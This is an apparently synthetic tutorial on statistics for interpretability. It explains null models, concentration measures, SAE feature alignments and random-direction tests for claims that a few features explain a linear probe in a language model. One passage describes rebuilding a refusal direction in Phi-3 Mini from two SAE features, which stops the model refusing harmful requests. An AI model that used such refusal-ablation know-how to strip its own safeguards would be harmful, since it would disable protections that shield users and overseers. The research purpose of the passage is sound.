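# Null models for testing whether a few features explain a trained linear classifier

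## The claim that a few features carry a classifier

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each measured value by a weight, adding up the products and a constant, and checking whether the total is above or below zero. Neuroscientists fit such classifiers to the activity of recorded neurons, and AI researchers fit them to the numbers that a language model computes internally. In both fields, researchers often report that a few neurons or learned features account for most of the classifier's weight. They can use a null model to estimate how much concentration would appear even in a classifier with no such structure.

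In a typical case, a researcher feeds thousands of true and false statements to a language model and records its activations, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces, at the end of each statement. She trains a true/false classifier on these lists, compares its weights with a catalogue of 16,384 features from the same layer, and reports that ten of them account for the classifier. Ten features are only 0.06% of the catalogue, so the finding sounds remarkable. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran almost this study on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. The 16 features closest to their classifier's weights had about half as much effect on the model's answers as another set of 16.

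### Why the weights are a direction

Write x for the list of activations, with one entry for each of the layer's d units. A unit is a single measured coordinate, such as one neuron in a network layer or one recorded neuron in a brain. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, d is 3,584. The classifier has one weight per unit, v₁ to v_d, and a constant b, and its score is

score(x) = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d + b.

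AI researchers call a classifier of this kind a probe, and neuroscientists call it a decoder.

Multiplying every weight and the constant by five makes every score five times larger but changes no score's sign, so every decision stays the same. The length of the weight vector therefore doesn't affect the decisions, but its direction does. The score rises fastest along this direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and moving at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged. Dividing the vector by its length gives the weight direction, w, which has length 1. Tiwari and colleagues' truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

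### Units and dictionaries

Whether a few features carry a classifier depends on the axes used to describe its direction, w. The simplest axes are the model's units. The squares of w's entries add up to 1, so each square is that unit's share of the direction. But it can be hard to tell what a unit represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A large weight on that neuron doesn't show which of the four the classifier depends on.

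One explanation for such neurons is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, each with its own combination of neurons. On that view, the natural axes are features, which are directions in activation space, usually learned, that are each meant to represent one property of the input. A set of M feature directions in d dimensions is called a dictionary, and M is usually larger than d.

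The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into M feature activations, f₁ to f_M, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder, which has nothing to do with the neuroscientist's decoder, rebuilds x as a weighted sum of M fixed directions:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M,

where c is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features. The collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released as *Gemma Scope*, which supplied the dictionary for Tiwari and colleagues, has sizes from 16,384 to about a million. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, went up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet,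 with fewer than 300 active on the average token (a word or piece of a word).

If we put the rebuilt x into the classifier's formula, then apart from a constant the score becomes f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + f_M(w·d_M). The alignment of feature i is w·dᵢ, which is how much the score rises when that feature's activation rises by one. The sum only approximates the original score because the SAE loses part of the activation. For Tiwari and colleagues, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals.

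When a dictionary has more features than dimensions, the squared alignments no longer add up to 1, and the same w can be written as a sum of features in many ways.

Feeding the classifier's weight vector w to the SAE's encoder is an unreliable way to find which features make it up. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tested this approach in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, using a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Four of the five strongest features were the same for the steering vector as for a vector of zeros, because the encoder's bias terms outweighed such a small input. The encoder also cannot return negative values, although a classifier may well have a strong negative weight on a feature. Signed alignments between w and the features avoid both problems.

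They do not remove the third complication, overlap between features. Mayne and colleagues found that one feature, which hardly ever fired on their prompts, had a strong positive alignment only because it pointed nearly opposite to a feature that mattered.

### Three things the claim can mean

"Ten features explain the classifier" can be a claim about concentration, prediction or use. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

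The concentration claim is that most of w sits on a few units, or that a few features have far larger alignments than the rest. It concerns only the weights, and the training method can produce this result on its own. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict when a language model will hallucinate (give a plausible but false answer). They trained their classifier with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of every weight and pushes most weights to exactly zero. Fewer than 0.1% of the model's neurons kept a weight, but an L1 penalty is designed to produce sparse weights. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure and then refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons. Depending on the dataset, between none and a quarter of the neurons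 selected with the L1 penalty were still among the top-ranked ones.

Tiwari and colleagues found the same instability in a logistic-regression probe. Its training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at every penalty strength they tried. But at the strongest penalty, only about 4 of its top 30 features were also in the unpenalised probe's top 30, a Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) of 0.07. They concluded that "the features the probe relies on" had no definite meaning for that probe, and used a direction with no penalty strength to tune.

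The prediction claim is that a classifier restricted to the chosen features does as well as one with access to everything. Gao and colleagues compared their neurons with an equal number of random ones. On trivia questions, using Mistral-7B, the chosen neurons gave 78.4% accuracy and the random ones 61.7%. This is good evidence that the selection beats chance, but it does not measure how much the full layer would add. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a harder comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* On each of 113 yes/no datasets, they kept the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those alone. They added this classifier to a toolkit of ordinary methods and used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset. The SAE classifiers won on 14 of the 113, and the toolkit's average test score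 fell slightly once it included them. Scores also rose with the number of features kept, which counts against the idea that ten features are generally enough.

Accuracy has two further weaknesses as evidence about particular features. First, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, it depends on the quality of both the feature ranking and the classifier that uses it. They paired rankings and classifiers in all combinations over 156 grammatical tests. In roughly half of these, one classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the other classifier with its own best ranking. Second, a wide enough layer makes linear prediction easy. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) tried to recover two hidden variables from a network with random, untrained weights.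 Once the network was about 100 units wide, the linear readout was nearly perfect, as good as from a trained network.

The use claim is the strongest: the language model, or the brain, relies on those features in producing its own behaviour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) gives a plain reason for doubt, since its experiments recovered linguistic properties from networks that could not use those properties for their task. Evidence for use has to come from changing the features and watching what happens. Tiwari and colleagues did this by ablation, subtracting the chosen features' contributions from the activations and letting the model carry on to its true/false answer. All the sets in their comparison had 16 features:

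| Features removed | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest alignment with the classifier | 6.1% |
| High in both alignment and the model's own sensitivity | 12.1% |
| Selected by alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The features most aligned with the classifier's weights do better than random ones, so the weights carry some information about which features the classifier uses. They are still a poor guide, mainly because alignment does not measure how strongly a feature fires. The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary.

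### Null hypotheses and p-values

A null hypothesis states precisely what would be true if the effect of interest were absent. The null distribution describes which results would then occur and how often. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Cavus and colleagues selected hallucination neurons separately on trivia questions and on biomedical questions. One selection had 10 neurons and the other 8, from a pool of 348,160, and 4 neurons were in both. Their null hypothesis was that each selection is a random draw from the pool, which gives an expected overlap of 10 × 8 / 348,160, or about 0.0002 neurons. Under this hypothesis, the probability of exactly one shared neuron is about 1 in 4,400. The p-value, which is the probability of four or more shared neurons,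 is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The p-value is small enough to rule out random selection, but random selection was never a plausible explanation for the overlap. If some neurons have unusually large or variable activity, the procedure might pick them on almost any dataset, which would produce the overlap without a shared mechanism for hallucination. The p-value does not rule out this explanation.

The claim about ten features needs a null model for a more basic reason. The ten features are picked for having the largest alignments, so their share of the squared total must be above k/M, here 10/16,384, unless all the alignments are equal in size. The gap is large even when w points in a random direction. With two units, the larger squared weight holds 82% of the total on average, compared with an even share of 50%. With 3,584 units, the top ten hold about 3%, compared with an even share of 0.28%. If 16,384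 alignments behaved like independent random numbers, the top ten would hold about 0.8% of the squared total, some thirteen times the 0.06% that made the original claim sound remarkable.

### The order of the test

1. Fix the claim. Decide whether it concerns concentration, prediction or use, and settle the dictionary and the number k before looking at the weights. Someone who tries several values of k and reports the most striking one needs a null that does the same.

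2. Choose the measure. For concentration this is usually the top-k share, the fraction of the summed squares that the k largest hold, or the explained norm, the fraction of w's squared length that k features together can rebuild. For prediction it is accuracy on data that played no part in choosing the features, and for use it is a change in behaviour.

3. Choose the null. The simplest is the isotropic null, which draws directions uniformly from all possible ones. It can be the wrong comparison, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) explains for an experiment on suppressing personal information in a model's output. A uniformly random direction is almost at right angles to the region where real activations lie, so pushing the model along it may do damage that has nothing to do with the property under study. The remedy there was a second control: for each selected feature,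 the directions of 20 other live features from the same dictionary, at matched strength.

4. Correct for dictionary size and correlation. Ten features out of 16,384 and ten out of a million are different findings, even for the same classifier. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the language model GPT-2. Many features of the larger one are near-copies of features in the smaller, alongside a long tail of new ones. Correlation makes the membership of the top ten uncertain as well. In Cavus and colleagues' data, 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in size with some other feature, so a slightly different sample could have put a stand-in on the list.

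5. Check by prediction or intervention. For a prediction claim, retrain on the k features and compare the result with the full classifier and with a size-matched random set, which is k features picked at random. For a use claim, suppress the features in the model and do the same to a random set. The second half of that instruction is easy to skip and can change the reading. When Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine hallucination neurons, the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.496 to 0.472, a statistically significant drop. With random neurons from the same layers it was 0.482, so more than half of the drop appeared without the selected neurons.

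## Measuring how concentrated the weights are

Several formulas summarize the concentration of a list of weights as a single number, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier. For example, a classifier on six units with weights 6, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 has squared weights of 36, 9, 4, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 52.

### Top-k share and participation ratio

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest squared weights divided by the sum of all the squared weights. In the example, the top-1 share is 36/52, or 69%, and the top-2 share is 45/52, or 87%. This measure suits claims about a specific number of features, such as "ten neurons hold most of the weight".

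Each unit's share is the squared cosine of the angle between w and that unit's axis. Using absolute weights instead of squared weights gives a top-1 share of 6/14, or 43%, so published shares are comparable only if they use the same definition.

The participation ratio does not require a choice of k:

PR = (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²)² / (v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + v_d⁴).

The participation ratio is exactly K if K weights are equal in size and the rest are zero. For the six units it is 52²/1,396, or about 1.9, so the weights are roughly as concentrated as two equal weights would be. Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used the ratio on networks that learn to generate images through one layer of visible units (the pixels) and one layer of hidden units. They wanted to count the weights that matter, but trained weights are never exactly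 zero, and a fixed cut-off did not work because the overall size of the weights differed between networks and between hidden units. The participation ratio ignores overall size. In their network for handwritten digits, each hidden unit began with weights of equal size on all 784 pixels. By the end of training, the average participation ratio had fallen to about a tenth of 784, although they had not imposed sparsity.

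The participation ratio can differ from the number of units that matter. Suppose that one unit in a layer of 3,584 holds half of the squared weight and the other 3,583 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 4.0, but only one unit stands out, since the top-1 share is 50% and the top-4 share is 50.04%. Without the many tiny weights, the ratio would be 1.

Tubiana and Monasson had the same problem when they counted strongly active hidden units. Their general formula replaces the squares with absolute values raised to any power a, and the fourth powers with absolute values raised to the power 2a. With a = 2, the many weakly active units inflated the count regardless of network size, so Tubiana and Monasson used a = 3 for activity and kept a = 2 for weights. With a = 3, the layer with one strong unit has a ratio of 1.03, and the six-unit example has 1.4 instead of 1.9.

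The same name is also used for a measure of data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike language models' outputs are, applies the formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are the variances of the data along its principal axes. The result is the effective number of dimensions in which the data vary, and it does not describe any classifier's weights.

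### The Gini and Hoyer indices

Economists developed the Gini index to measure how unequally wealth is distributed, and it works in the same way for weights. Sort the N absolute weights from smallest to largest and call them c₁ to c_N, with total C. Then

G = 1 − 2 × [c₁(N − ½) + c₂(N − 1½) + … + c_N(½)] / (N × C).

The index is 0 when all weights are equal and 1 − 1/N when one unit holds everything. The Hoyer index compares the sum of the absolute weights with the length of the vector:

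H = (√N − C/‖v‖) / (√N − 1).

It runs from 0 to exactly 1. For the six units, G is 0.38 and H is 0.35.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested fifteen measures against six criteria. For example, a measure should fall when some of a large entry's size is moved to a small one, rise when zeros are added to the list, and stay the same when the list is duplicated. Only the Gini index met all six criteria. The Hoyer index failed only the duplication criterion, and κ₄, which is 1 divided by the participation ratio, failed three.

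The objections to κ₄ apply less strongly to the participation ratio. Hurley and Rickard's counterexample for transfers moves 0.01 of absolute weight from the middle entry of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest, and κ₄ rises when it should fall. If the transfer is in squared weight, which the top-k share sums, the participation ratio always moves in the right direction. Dividing the ratio by N, as Tubiana and Monasson did, fixes the other two failures. Hurley and Rickard also worried that κ₄ hardly changes until a list of ones and zeros is nearly all zeros. For such a list, the participation ratio equals the number of ones, so it falls steadily as zeros replace them.

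The Gini index has a weakness that matters more for claims about a few units. It describes the whole distribution, so a single dominant unit can vanish in it:

| Measure | Six units | One strong unit among 3,584 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 69% | 50% |
| Participation ratio | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Gini index, absolute weights | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Gini index, squared weights | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Hoyer index | 0.35 | 0.29 |

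The Gini index of the second classifier's absolute weights is 0.02, which is almost perfectly even, although one unit holds half of the squared weight. A direction drawn at random in a wide layer has an index of about 0.41. A high Gini index is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a few units to hold much of a classifier's squared weight.

### Raw weights and contributions

All these measures so far use the weights alone. A unit with a large weight may barely vary from one input to the next, in which case it does little to separate them. The share of the score's variance takes this into account by multiplying each squared weight by the variance of its unit:

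share of unit i = vᵢ²σᵢ² / (v₁²σ₁² + v₂²σ₂² + … + v_d²σ_d²),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of unit i across the data.

If the six units have standard deviations of 0.5, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the products of weight and standard deviation are 3, 6, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares again add up to 52. The top-1 share is still 69% and the participation ratio is still 1.9, but unit 2 now has the largest share, and unit 1's share has dropped from 69% to 17%. Two researchers could therefore report the same 69% for the same classifier but name different units, because one scaled the weights by standard deviation and the other did not.

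The formula is exact only if the units are uncorrelated. If units 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score would be 70 instead of 52, and the extra 18 would come from the two units jointly.

Standardisation, the usual way to put units on a common scale, subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation. On standardised data, the same classifier has weight vᵢσᵢ on unit i, so its ordinary top-k share becomes the share of the score's variance.

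The choice matters most when units have different or arbitrary scales, as with recorded neurons. Suppose a researcher rescales unit 2 so that every reading is a tenth as large. Its weight must rise from 3 to 30 to leave the decisions unchanged, which raises its share of the squared weights from 17% to 95%. Its share of the variance stays the same.

Standardising before training can also change the classifier itself. A penalty on large weights limits the use of units with small standard deviations, because such units need large weights to affect the score. Standardisation removes this disadvantage, but it also scales up units that hardly vary, including ones whose small variation is only noise. A report should therefore state whether the researchers standardised the data before fitting, after fitting or not at all.

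Raw weights are still the right choice for some claims, such as those about pushing each unit by the same fixed amount, because the score then changes in proportion to the raw weight. Variance shares describe how the score varies across a particular dataset, so they change with the dataset. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has a tiny share on ordinary text, but it may determine the score on the few tokens where it fires.

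Tiwari and colleagues measured how far the two rankings can diverge on their truth classifier. To rank features by contribution, they gave each one a number between 0 and 1 and trained these numbers to reproduce the classifier's score with as few features as possible. Only 3 of the top 16 features were also among the 16 with the largest alignments. Removing the 16 chosen by contribution shifted the classifier's score by 40%, and removing the 16 most aligned shifted it by 16%. The set chosen by contribution had an advantage in this comparison because it was fitted to that score. Even so, a ranking by alignment alone misses features that produce much of the score.

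### Alignments and explained norm

The simplest description of a weight direction is a list of its alignments with each feature in a dictionary. The feature directions must all have length 1. Otherwise, doubling the length of an SAE's decoder direction and halving that feature's activations would double its dot product with the weight direction, even though the SAE's reconstructions would not change.

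The top-k share works for alignments as it does for weights, except that the total is no longer 1. Suppose there are three features in three dimensions. Feature 1 points along the first axis, feature 2 points along the second, and feature 3 is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which is close to the diagonal between them. Let w be an equal mixture of features 1 and 2, about 0.71 of each. The squared alignments are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.89, which sum to 1.89. Feature 3 has the largest, giving a top-1 share of 47%, even though the mixture doesn't include it.

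The explained norm measures something more concrete, namely how much of w a set of k features can rebuild:

explained norm = 1 − ‖w − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_k d_k)‖²,

where w has length 1 and the coefficients a₁ to a_k are the best possible for those features. The best pair here is features 1 and 2, which rebuild w completely.

If the directions are all at right angles, as the units are, the two measures give the same result. *COMPOT* (2026), a paper on compressing transformers, contains the proof. The squared error equals a constant plus the squared distance between the coefficients and the alignments, so keeping the k largest alignments and setting the rest to zero is best. This method fails when features overlap, and the best set is then hard to find because a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of ten.

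### Rebuilding the direction by pursuit

Sparse pursuit avoids that search by adding one feature at a time:

1. Find the feature with the largest alignment, positive or negative, with the part of w that is still unexplained. At the start this is w itself.
2. Add the feature to the set.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the features in the set, so that together they rebuild w as closely as possible.
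4. Subtract the rebuilt vector from w, and repeat until the set has k features.

This version is orthogonal matching pursuit. Plain matching pursuit skips the refit and only subtracts the newest feature's contribution. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which builds matching pursuit into the encoder of an SAE, notes that without the refit, the remainder is orthogonal only to the latest feature. Gradient pursuit adjusts all the coefficients at each step, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but does not solve for the best ones exactly.

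Pursuit can miss the best set of k features. In the three-feature example, it starts with feature 3, which explains 89% of the norm of w. It then adds feature 1 (feature 2 would do equally well), and refitting gives coefficients of 0.85 and 0.14. This pair explains 90% of the norm, whereas features 1 and 2 together would have explained 100%. A pursuit result is therefore a lower bound on how much of the norm the best k features explain, and any null model has to use the same pursuit on its random directions.

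With enough steps, a high explained norm is also guaranteed if the dictionary spans the whole space, as most dictionaries with more features than dimensions do. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates a theorem from 1993 that matching pursuit converges to the part of the input that lies within the span of the dictionary. The explained norm is therefore informative only when k is small, and a plot of it against k is more useful than a single value.

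Perfect reconstruction from two features does not show that they are the right two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction. Infinitely many SAEs reconstruct them without error, and two of these SAEs can have features almost at right angles to each other's. For example, an SAE can have two features that lie 80° from the direction on opposite sides. Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the direction, but about 2.9 times their sum gives the original direction because their sideways parts cancel. Another SAE can do the same with a different sideways direction. Researchers who report an explained norm should also report the coefficients, since large coefficients on features whose sideways parts cancel are a warning sign.

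### Passing the direction through the encoder

Passing w through the SAE's encoder would be simpler than pursuit, but w is so small that the encoder's biases outweigh it. Mayne and colleagues showed this for steering vectors, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and a dictionary of 16,384 features. Their main steering vector was for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, one ending in the corrigible answer and one in the other answer, and averaged the differences. Some researchers build classifiers the same way, by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's, so the results apply directly to those classifiers.

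The strongest feature for the corrigibility vector had an activation of 95.0, compared with 89.1 for a vector of zeros. The same two features ranked first and second, in that order, for all seven behaviours tested.

Scaling up the steering vector does not solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a component, whatever the text, that is large and negative along the direction of that strongest feature, and the SAE learned a large positive bias to cancel it. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes this component from the steering vector, and scaling cannot restore it, but the encoder still adds the bias. A classifier's weight direction isn't an activation either, so there is no reason to expect the biases to suit it.

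The encoder also cannot return negative values, but about half of the differences in feature activation between the two kinds of prompt are negative. Of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the behaviour. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 largest differences were negative.

Pursuit avoids the bias because it uses only the decoder directions, and it can handle negative features if it allows negative coefficients. Nearly opposite features remain ambiguous, because a negative amount of one is almost the same as a positive amount of the other. Mayne and colleagues found such a pair, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. They suggested that both readings may be equally valid for the vector alone, and that the right one may depend on the activations to which the vector is applied. As a remedy,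 they proposed, but did not test, encoding the two sets of activations separately and subtracting the results. Every input to the encoder is then a real activation, and the differences can be negative, but each difference includes SAE error from both encodings.

### A refusal direction from two features

The forum report *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes an apparently successful use of gradient pursuit. Following Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, the researchers used the method to rebuild a refusal direction from two SAE features in Phi-3 Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Removing such a direction from a model's activations makes it stop refusing harmful requests. Judging by the texts that activated them most, both features were related to refusal, and one of them responded more to apologies. The rebuilt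 direction worked at least as well as the original at stopping refusals, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not fall.

Two other methods gave the same pair of features. One was a different sparse-fitting algorithm, tuned to return two features. It used the same dictionary and target, so its agreement adds little evidence. The other encoded harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracted the averages, much as Mayne and colleagues proposed. Its agreement is better evidence because the method started from the model's activations on prompts, not from the refusal direction.

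The result is still fragile. It rests on 100 samples and one judge model. The researchers took the direction from the difference in weights between the original model and a copy altered to stop refusing, and they had to use the second component of that difference because the first didn't work. Four features performed better overall than either more or fewer. The same approach gave a weaker result for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. On two versions of Gemma, no sparse combination of features reproduced the effect of the sycophancy vector.

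A report should give both how closely the features rebuild a direction and how well the rebuilt direction works, because a rebuilt direction can work well without a high explained norm. If a direction rebuilt from two features beats the original, the original probably contained parts unrelated to refusal, which the features may have left out.

### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim | Measure | Main weakness |
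|---|---|---|
| A stated number of units holds most of the weight | Top-k share of squared weights | Depends on each unit's scale |
| The weight sits on few units, number not stated | Participation ratio | A long tail of small weights inflates it |
| The weights are uneven overall | Gini or Hoyer index | One dominant unit may hardly register |
| A few units cause most of the variation in the score | Share of the score's variance | Ignores correlation and depends on the dataset |
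| A few features point along w | Top-k share of squared alignments | Counts overlapping features more than once |
| A few features can rebuild w | Explained norm, from pursuit with refitting | Different sets can do equally well |

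## Building the random-direction test

The isotropic null treats w as a random direction, with all directions equally likely, so it favours neither the units nor any other set of axes. The test compares a classifier's concentration with that of many directions drawn this way.

### The procedure

For a classifier on d units and a claim about its top-k share, the test has six steps.

1. Scale the classifier's weight vector to length 1, square the entries and add up the k largest. This is the observed share.
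2. Draw a Gaussian vector g, which is a list of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).
3. Divide g by its length. The result is a uniformly random direction, because the probability density of g depends only on its length and is therefore the same in every direction.
4. Compute the top-k share of this random direction, choosing its own k largest entries afresh.
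5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times, and let b be the number of draws whose share is at least as large as the observed one.
6. Report p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

Mistakes are easiest to make in step 4, where the researcher might reuse the ten units that were largest in w instead of selecting the ten largest units for each random direction. In a layer of 3,584 units, the reused units hold 0.28% of a random direction's weight on average, while its own ten largest hold 3.0%.

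The draws also have to be Gaussian, because uniform draws or random signs would make an ordinary classifier look concentrated by comparison. With numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, no entry can be much larger than the rest, so the top ten hold about 0.84% of the squared norm. With random signs (every entry +1 or −1), all the entries are the same size, so the top ten always hold 0.28%.

The researcher must treat each draw exactly as she treats w, including any pursuit or search for the most striking k. A small participation ratio means concentration, so b counts the draws whose ratio is less than or equal to the observed one. A random direction has a participation ratio of about d/3, or 1,195 for 3,584 units.

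### Why the p-value has a floor

The formula in step 6 counts the observed direction as one of the draws. If the null hypothesis is true, w is another random direction, and its share is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 shares. With 999 draws, p is 0.05 when 49 of them have shares at least as large as the observed one. The observed share then ranks 50th out of 1,000, and the probability of ranking in the top 50 under the null hypothesis is 5%.

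When no draw reaches the observed share, b is 0 and p is 1/(B + 1), the smallest value the test can give. Dividing b by B instead would give a p-value of zero, which would imply that a random direction could never produce such a share, and a finite number of draws can't establish that.

In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a speech model represents a requested way of speaking, such as hesitant or warm, in a similar form across different sentences. They used the same p-value formula as the random-direction test, but built the null distribution from 1,000 shuffles of the labels. A simple classifier picked the right one of 80 labels 9.49% of the time, compared with 1.25% after shuffling. The average cosine similarity between examples with the same label was 0.285, compared with 0.017 after shuffling. Both results have p = 1/1001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 shuffles,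 even though the classifier was wrong more than 90% of the time. The p-values therefore cannot show which result is further from chance.

The floor matters most when a researcher runs many tests. To test 10,000 directions and keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the simplest correction requires p to be at most 0.000005 for each. That takes at least 199,999 draws per test, although directions with the same units and k can all use the same draws. For a single test, 999 draws are usually enough. If the true p-value is 0.05, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.007 with 999 draws and about 0.002 with 9,999.

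### Why the alignments of a random direction are nearly normal

A formula gives the average top-k share over random directions without simulation. It starts from the dot product of a random direction with a fixed vector u of length 1, such as a unit's axis or a feature.

All directions are equally likely, so the dot product has the same distribution for every u, and u can be the axis of the first unit. The dot product is then the first entry of the random direction. Its average is 0 because each value is as likely as its negative. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and the variance of the dot product is exactly 1/d.

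The dot product of g with u is exactly standard normal, because it is a weighted sum of independent standard normal numbers whose squared weights add up to 1. The alignment is this dot product divided by the length of g, which hardly varies in many dimensions. For d = 3,584, the length is about 59.9, give or take 1.2%. The alignment is therefore almost normal, with standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.0167 in this layer. An alignment of 0.05 is three standard deviations from zero, and only about one random direction in 370 would have an alignment at least that large, positive or negative.

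Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same derivation to predict what proportion of an SAE's features never fire. An SAE's encoder starts training with random weight directions. If the average activation vector is long compared with the variation around it, a feature that points away from that average receives a negative input on every token and never fires. They calculated the proportion of such features from the normal approximation, with no fitting, and the predictions closely matched SAEs on artificial data with only 50 dimensions. Across 454 layers of real models, the rank correlation between the predictor and the proportion of features that never fired was 0.82. The formula predicted slightly too many such features on some layers, which they traced to activations with extreme values and not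 to the random directions. For random directions, the approximation seems safe at the widths of language-model layers.

### The expected top-k share

Let z be an entry of the random direction multiplied by √d, so that z is approximately standard normal and z² averages 1. Among M such values (for units, M = d), the k largest in size are roughly those beyond a threshold t, chosen so that a fraction k/M of normal numbers has |z| above t. Their share of the total is

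expected top-k share ≈ (k/M) × (average of z² when |z| > t).

The average is 1 + t·φ(t)/Q(t), where φ is the standard normal density and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

For ten units out of 3,584, k/M is 0.279%. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.99 in absolute value with that probability, so t = 2.99. The normal density at t is 0.00457 and the upper-tail probability Q is 0.00140, so the average of z² above the threshold is 10.8. The expected share is therefore 0.279% × 10.8, or 3.0%.

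A statistics package can compute the expected share in one line, because the share equals the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds t². The table gives the expected shares for a layer of 3,584 units.

| Units counted (k) | Random set of k units | Largest k units of a random direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028% | 0.42% | 15.1 |
| 10 | 0.28% | 3.0% | 10.8 |
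| 50 | 1.4% | 10.9% | 7.8 |
| 100 | 2.8% | 18.4% | 6.6 |
| 448 | 12.5% | 50% | 4.0 |

In a random direction, the largest eighth of the units thus account for half of the squared weight. The formula gives slightly high values for very small k because it treats the threshold as fixed. For the single largest unit, it gives 0.42%, while the exact average is 0.40%. For the ten largest units, the two values are the same after rounding.

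In a random direction, the ten units with the largest weights hold a larger share of the squared weight when the layer is narrower. Their share is about 4.8% in a layer of 2,048 units, about 14% in a layer of 512, and more than 40% in a recording of 100 neurons. So if ten neurons out of 100 carry 40% of a decoder's squared weight, that is not evidence of concentration.

The same formula applies to the alignments with a dictionary of more than d features if those alignments behave like independent numbers. They may not if the features overlap.

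The test needs the standard deviation of the share across random directions as well as the average. For ten units out of 3,584, the standard deviation is only about 0.2 percentage points, so an observed share of 4% is nearly five standard deviations above the average, although it is just one percentage point higher.

### Why a random set of units is the wrong comparison

Applying a size-matched random set to weight shares means picking ten units at random, adding up their squared weights in w, and comparing the sum with that of the top ten. The average sum is 0.28% for any w, because each unit is equally likely to be picked.

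The top ten units always rank first in this comparison because they are the ten with the most weight. As long as the tenth and eleventh largest weights differ in size, every other set of ten holds less. There are about 10²⁹ ways to pick ten units from 3,584, so a researcher who draws 1,000 random sets will practically always get p = 1/1001, whether the weights come from a classifier trained on excellent data or from a list of random numbers.

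The size of the gap is not informative either. For a random direction, the top ten features hold 10.8 times as much weight as an average set of ten. So a report that "the top ten features carry eleven times more weight than ten random features" describes what a random direction would produce. The comparison rules out only that all the weights are about the same size, which nobody expects of a trained classifier.

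An even share of k/d is the right baseline when the choice of units or directions didn't depend on w. Examples are neurons identified in an earlier experiment and directions that have no effect on the rest of the model. In one small language model, 1,536 of a layer's 2,048 dimensions had no effect on anything after it. A random direction has on average 75% of its squared length in those dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1.35 percentage points. A trained feature with a larger share wastes more of its length there than chance would predict.

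Random feature sets of the same size are also a fair control for interventions, because the chosen features can have no more effect than random ones. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the 50 most active SAE features from a small puzzle-solving network. On Sudoku, maze and grid puzzles, the effect was no different from removing 50 random features.

### A published measurement without a baseline

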